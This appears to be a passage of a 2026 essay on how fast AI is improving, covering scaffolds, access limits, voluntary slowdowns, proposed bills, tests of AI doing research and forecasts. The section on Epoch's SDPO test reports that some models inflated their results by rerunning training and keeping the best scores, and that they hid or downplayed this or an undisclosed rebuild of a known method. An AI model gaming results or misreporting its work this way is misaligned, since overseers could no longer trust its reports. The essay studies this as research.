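### How much came from scaffolds and how much from training

The loop that scaffolds run changed little. ReAct, one of the scaffolds METR uses, runs much the same loop as Auto-GPT. Better scaffolds manage long records more carefully and give a model more convenient tools, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the models.

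Anthropic's first computer-use system completed about 15% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary jobs on a computer. Three months later, OpenAI's Operator completed 38%. Both worked by taking a screenshot, choosing a click or a keystroke, and taking another screenshot, but OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train Operator's model to work with a screen.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that AI time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling about every seven and a half months) and about tenfold a year afterwards (doubling about every 3.6 months). The essay attributes the faster growth to companies starting to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up much of their computing budget. METR's November update found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which suggests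 that the slowdown had not yet come.

Older models are hard to run in newer scaffolds. When METR (2026) revised its time horizon estimates in January, it re-estimated them for only 14 of 33 models. One reason it gave was that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the part of the scaffold that lets a model call tools. Later models were trained to call tools, so a simple loop is enough for them.

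Scaffolds still affect performance, especially speed. In OpenAI's simulations on a newer version of OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI also rewrote parts of its own scaffold, Codex. On a different test, the new model and new scaffold together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, but OpenAI did not say how much each contributed. Running a 2026 model in Auto-GPT's original loop and GPT-4 in a 2026 scaffold would better separate the two effects.

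Who can end a restriction depends on whether it takes a loop or further training. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could write a loop, and many people did, but only a developer with the model's weights and a lot of computing power could train it to act reliably. A rule against that training would have applied to a handful of companies and left outsiders with something closer to Auto-GPT. Such a rule might have delayed useful agents much longer than a rule against loops, though training for other purposes, such as programming, would also have improved agents.

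### Who may use the newest models

Limits on access have also become shorter. OpenAI kept a waiting list for developers who wanted to use GPT-3 for 17 months, until November 2021. In 2026, it first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and said it would open the model to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Gemini 4 Argon, more tightly. Only selected users had access on 28 October 2026, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked it first on the firm's index of general ability, nine points above Argon. By 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. Google could decide who used Carbon, but within three weeks people without access could get a model that scored at least as high from a competitor.

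Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to assess because the measurements are poor. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, along with the warning about horizons above 16 hours. By late November, anyone who paid for ChatGPT could use GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon was about a working week. So a rival probably matched Mythos Preview on long programming tasks within about six months, and perhaps much sooner.

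The rivals did not need to copy anything to catch up this quickly, because they were already training similar models. The lag between the leading American companies is therefore short whether or not the leader restricts its model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that these companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

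Epoch's index of general ability suggests an even shorter lag between the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch had estimated in September that the record was rising by about 14 points a year, so two points represent about seven weeks. Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, so this gap overstates Astra's lead in some fields. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, so the true lag could be longer or shorter.

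Models with downloadable weights matter more for the restricted stage, because nobody can withdraw them. A user can remove their refusals, add a loop and train them further. Meta's OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3 and was roughly comparable to it, but Meta gave the full model only to researchers who applied. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 16 months after the original GPT-4 and roughly matched it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1, about four months after o1's first public version. These three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the lag can be very short when the new idea is a training method that others can work out for themselves.

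Price also restricts access, but it falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and software cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $16,000 in three years. The prices customers pay for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster. A small business may therefore be able to afford an ability a few years after only governments and large companies could, unless the owner keeps the model secret and nobody else builds a similar one.

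However, China's lag behind the United States could grow because China is short of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

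The two sites differ by a factor of about fourteen. If the computing used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, as it did over the past decade, that gap equals nearly two years of growth. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers lag by at most half that, so they have apparently made up much of the difference in other ways, such as more efficient software, chips elsewhere and lessons from published work. Those methods may not keep working if the gap in computing widens. A longer lag would give American companies more time to hold back a model before a Chinese one matched it, but it would not reduce competition among the American companies.

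### Delays by choice

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

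According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. It is still selling its existing products but has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

A lead in AI rarely exceeds a few months, so the six-week delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Its effect on the field is probably much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI will advance, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. This is probably partly because Anthropic continues its research on a smaller scale, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run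 would have used. Its competitors also carry on as before.

In a second change, which applies directly to research feedback, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable models. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law.

A fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. Suppose each round of improvement takes three months and the next round can't begin until the wait is over. A 14-day wait makes each round about 15% longer, and a 90-day wait doubles it. If AI shortens the rounds to one month, the 14-day wait makes each round nearly 50% longer, and the 90-day wait makes it four times as long. A wait also sets a minimum length for each round, which rules out the growth towards infinity that Ord analysed. In practice the older model would continue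 to do research during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller than these figures.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He relies instead on what he calls a race to the top, in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He says Anthropic has asked new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice had persuaded them to join, and that those companies soon took more interest in that practice. This may work for practices that are easy to adopt, but a competitor seems less likely to copy a six-week delay to recruit a few more engineers.

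In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should set its own pace, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it down. Karpf thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable, and that letting a few of them compete without restraint is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough, since he also asks for legislation. His outline includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Companies that would not slow down alone may accept a rule that slows everyone, as the two trading firms had reason to.

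### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter rule in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed traits that might lead to it. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Of these measures, the ban on systems with precursor traits matters most for restricted AI, because it would apply before anyone had built a superintelligence. Officials would have to decide which abilities are precursors, and today's general agents may already have some of them.

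In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. This would restrict only one use of AI agents. Companies could still sell them for accounting or customer service, so their customers would resist the ban less, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing it. A programming agent that fixes a bug in an accounting system can also fix one in the software that trains the next model, and the two jobs may look almost the same. An inspector would need to see what the company was using the agent for, which is one argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

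Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. The Sanders and Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

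## How soon: tests of AI at research, and forecasts of the interval

A ban on AI that builds better AI would hurt a company very little if AI could not yet do useful research, and a great deal if it could. Researchers have looked into whether it can by giving models whole research projects and by studying how much models contribute inside the companies that make them. The models have mostly failed the projects, but at least one company appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI.

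### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent something that people had only recently invented. That invention was SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each of them 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

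Epoch scored each result as a share of the improvement SDPO achieved. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%, but made training much slower. At equal training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying existing methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about three points above the average, even if the new method has no effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its own reruns in its write-up.

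This makes it harder for a company to make up for a low success rate by making many attempts. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such projects, five of them produce a real improvement, and a tenth of the failures come with a false claim of success. Someone then has to check about 105 claims to find the five good ones. Checking takes little work if it only means rerunning a program, but much more if an expert has to work out whether an idea is new.

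GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not disclose. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

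Epoch compared the models with a single human success, which is a harsh standard because many of researchers' own projects fail. A typical human researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either. The result is good evidence that these models could not invent reliably, but weaker evidence about how they compare with an average researcher.

### Two rejected papers

Epoch's models had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no such score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built to handle. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000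 to spend on running the model and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

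The agents failed mostly through poor judgment. The one working on personas set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on unsuitable data, and left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. An AI reviewer rejected every draft they sent it, often for reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research.

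That last failure might be easier to fix than the others. If models can already recognize bad research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody can yet tell whether the AI reviewer recognizes quality or rejects everything. Testing it on a few good papers would help show which.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, so borderline verdicts would have been weak evidence, but these verdicts were not borderline. The researchers also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures.

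Later models have had similar trouble. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models all fell short of the target in a November 2026 test of 25 machine-learning research problems, with 12 hours for each attempt. METR, the evaluation group behind the time-horizon measurements, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on tasks from Epoch's work, which include planning research projects.

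### Does progress depend on this kind of judgment?

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two members of the Kirgis team, discuss what the rejections imply. They expect AI to bring quick progress wherever a computer can check success, such as in making models cheaper to run. They do not expect this to lead to explosive progress in every area, because the slowest part of research would hold back the rest. They acknowledge that they are known for this position, having argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually.

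Their paper with Kirgis is more cautious. It notes that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. A company may need only a few good research directions a year, but an enormous amount of engineering to pursue each one. If so, agents without judgment could still greatly speed up its progress as long as people chose the directions.

OpenAI gave an example of this division of labour in July 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that Sol had worked from a fairly vague prompt. But Kirgis and colleagues observe that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the models doesn't mention Sol's contribution, so outsiders can't tell how difficult the work was or how much people helped.

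These tests undermine the strongest form of the feedback argument, in which a company's restricted research system builds a general one on its own. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which the same system makes a few hundred human researchers several times as productive.

### What 26% of the work means

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale that Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) had proposed in June:

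| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasionally helps, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of a task that a person drives |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company collected about 15,000 development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Of the work, 26% was at level 4, more than 90% was at level 3 or above,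 and none reached level 5.

Using one Claude model to grade the work of others allows the index to cover thousands of tasks, but a grader that rates AI too highly would inflate the whole index. The line between levels 3 and 4 is also a matter of judgment. If Claude had been just below that line on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work across it in six months. The rise is still too large to dismiss, though "led" here means that a person assigned the work, supervised it and approved the result.

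Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If the 26% of tasks had taken 26% of everyone's time, and Claude now did them instantly while the other tasks took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks. It could also be smaller, because even a company that hands over every task will gain little if it spends most of its time waiting for training runs to finish.

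The figure for code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A 90% share could mean that engineers who used to write 100 lines a day still write 100 while Claude adds 900, so the company gets ten times as much code. It could also mean that they now write ten while Claude writes 90, so the company gets no more code than before but its engineers have more time for other things.

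### From more code to faster research

The amount of code is more informative than Claude's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this implies about research. In his simplest model:

gain in a researcher's output = *M*ᵝ

Here *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If that share was half, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. The gain is far below eight because, in the model, AI helps only with code, and extra code becomes less and less useful without more of everything else.

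Kwa found that the gain depends little on how well code can substitute for the other half of the job, staying between about 2.7 and 3.1 over a wide range of assumptions. If code were a poor substitute, researchers would write only as much as they needed and spend the time they saved on other work. If it were a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time producing it, so an eightfold increase in code would imply a smaller speedup per hour.

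The more serious doubt is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines as before for the same task, a researcher's gain falls to about a factor of two. People also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as one that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project.

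Research also needs computing power, so progress speeds up less than the researchers do. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With the same amount of computing, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's October filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The same formulas would imply that researchers were 6.7 times as productive and that progress was almost three times as fast. Few people think the company sped up that much over the summer. The extra code was probably worth much less per line, so the amount of code alone is a poor basis for estimating research speed.

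Asking people directly is not much better. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. When METR (2026) tried to run a newer version of that experiment, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the experiment probably underestimated the benefit.

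### An outside estimate

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

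The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of general ability. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found a speedup of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier models, which would exaggerate the speedup, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors'.

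METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, so AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This matches the figure from Kwa's model, but the agreement is partly luck, because both estimates are very uncertain and come from the same organization. METR was more confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing. It also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

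Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance for research, but it matters because Anthropic has promised extra precautions at a factor of two. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

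A doubled pace is a large change, but it doesn't mean that progress will keep speeding up. If a more general system was four years away at the old pace, it is two years away at the new one, and it would arrive sooner only if the pace rose further. METR's figure covers about a year, which is too short to show whether the speedup is growing. It also measures progress on well-specified tasks, which would hardly reveal the failures of judgment seen in the research tests.

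### Forecasts of the interval

People on the forecasting site Metaculus have been predicting what happens after the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single AI has to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a test of common-sense language and on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college admissions test), and explore every room of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. An AI could do all that and still be unable to do most office jobs.

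Matthew_Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) asks about the first superintelligent oracle. In late October 2025 its median forecast was 22.4 months, with a displayed range of 5 to 159 months. A similar question, casens' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), asks about the first superintelligent AI. Its median forecast at that time was 32.8 months, with a displayed range of 9 to 135 months. These forecasts predate most of the research tests and company measurements from 2026.

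The two medians are 10.4 months apart, but this is not a forecast of how long a superintelligent oracle would exist before anyone built a full superintelligence, because the difference between two medians can differ from the median gap. Suppose three futures are equally likely, with the oracle arriving after 10, 22 or 100 months and superintelligence after 24, 33 or 102. The medians are 22 and 33, so they differ by 11 months. If the arrival times are paired in order, the gaps are 14, 11 and 2 months, with a median of 11. But if the oracle arrives at 10 months in the future where superintelligence arrives at 33, and at 22 months in the one where it arrives at 24, the gaps are 23, 2 and 2 months, with a median of 2.

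In both cases the average gap is nine months, so subtracting averages would give the average gap if the same people had answered both questions with the same definitions in mind. But Metaculus displayed medians, and the two groups of forecasters were different, with 240 people answering about the oracle and 332 about superintelligence. The two sets of forecasts are also not fully consistent, because the upper end of the range was later for the oracle than for superintelligence, although a superintelligence could presumably answer questions at least as well as an oracle.

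A better question would ask directly how many months will pass between the first superintelligent oracle and the first agent of similar ability, and would allow zero as an answer. Developers now train models to act before releasing them, so zero might be the most common answer.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, comes closer to the interval that matters for a narrow research system. In it, a superhuman programmer arrives in early 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, after AI has taken over the research. In December 2025 the project published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than the scenario had, largely because it forecast less help from AI before then. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic now suggests that this forecast of AI's early help was too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential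 RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the estimate as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule.

Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projected Anthropic's automation index forward and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. The public starting and ending figures, under 1% in February and 26% in August, are a weak basis for this forecast. If February's share was 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 50% in early 2027 and 90% in late 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 50% by October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Both projections are for level 4, work that AI leads under supervision. If the last few tasks need abilities that models lack, the share at level 5 could stay near zero long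 after the level 4 share has passed 90%.

Other forecasters are less confident about the near future. In October 2026 FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its own two thresholds for automated research by the end of 2027. Google had said that Gemini 4 Argon reached neither. The chance that a model crosses a threshold may be higher, since the company might not detect or disclose it.

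### How earlier forecasts went wrong

The largest survey of experts dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, asked almost 3,000 AI researchers about the future. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do everything people do at work better and more cheaply. When the survey asked about fully automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved to 2116. An AI that can do every task in an occupation can do the occupation, so the two dates should have been close. The 69-year difference suggests that the respondents had no settled view and that the wording of the question strongly influenced their answers.

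The same researchers expected that, as soon as 2028, AI would be able to download an open language model and fine-tune it without help. The agent in the personas experiment was already fine-tuning open models in the summer of 2026, as a routine step in a larger project.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most underestimated AI. The public and superforecasters were furthest off, although superforecasters have an excellent record on other subjects. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score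 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

People who study the feedback loop have made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team, before it began its work at Anthropic, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Forecasters' past underestimates of AI progress may not justify shortening forecasts of the interval. Most of the surprises were about revenue and tests with clear answers, where the fast and slow views disagree least. A forecaster who badly underestimated AI performance on FrontierMath could still be right that AI will take years to develop research judgment. The record is a good reason to distrust confident long forecasts, though it is a weaker reason to trust any particular short one.

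### Measurements that would help

The most useful measurement would be how long software takes to double in efficiency once AI does nearly all the research. In the growth model, each doubling takes less time than the last if the returns to research are above 1, and more time if they are below 1. Accurate measurements of three doublings would be enough to show which is happening, and a company could publish the doubling times without revealing how it achieved the gains.

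Such a measurement requires a definition of efficiency that works for different models. One definition, from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), is how much more computing an earlier team, using the methods of its own time and given about three months to adapt, would have needed to match the newer model. To isolate the gains from software, a company would have to subtract the growth in its actual computing. It would also have to report how much computing its experiments used, since faster progress with ten times as many computers is poor evidence that the loop works by itself.

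Ordinary experiments are difficult because developers refuse to work without AI, but a company could compare models. It could randomly assign some research teams the newest model and others the model from six months earlier. People who do not know which team produced which results would then judge them. Few researchers would refuse a model they were happily using half a year ago. If the newest model made coding much faster but the research no better, that would support the slow view.

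Epoch and Kirgis's team both plan to repeat their tests. The results would be easier to interpret if the tests included a human comparison group with the same starting point and computing resources, and enough projects to measure a success rate. A rise from one publishable paper in 100 attempts to one in ten would matter a great deal to a company that can afford 1,000 attempts, even though the agent would still fail most of the time.

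Anthropic could also make its index more useful by reporting the hours people still spend on each kind of task. If AI takes over more tasks but human hours per unit of progress barely fall, people still limit the pace of progress. If those hours fall steadily, including the hours spent choosing directions and interpreting results, AI is supplying the judgment it lacked in the summer of 2026. Genewein and colleagues call tracking such indicators a relatively modest measure that could disproportionately benefit forecasting.
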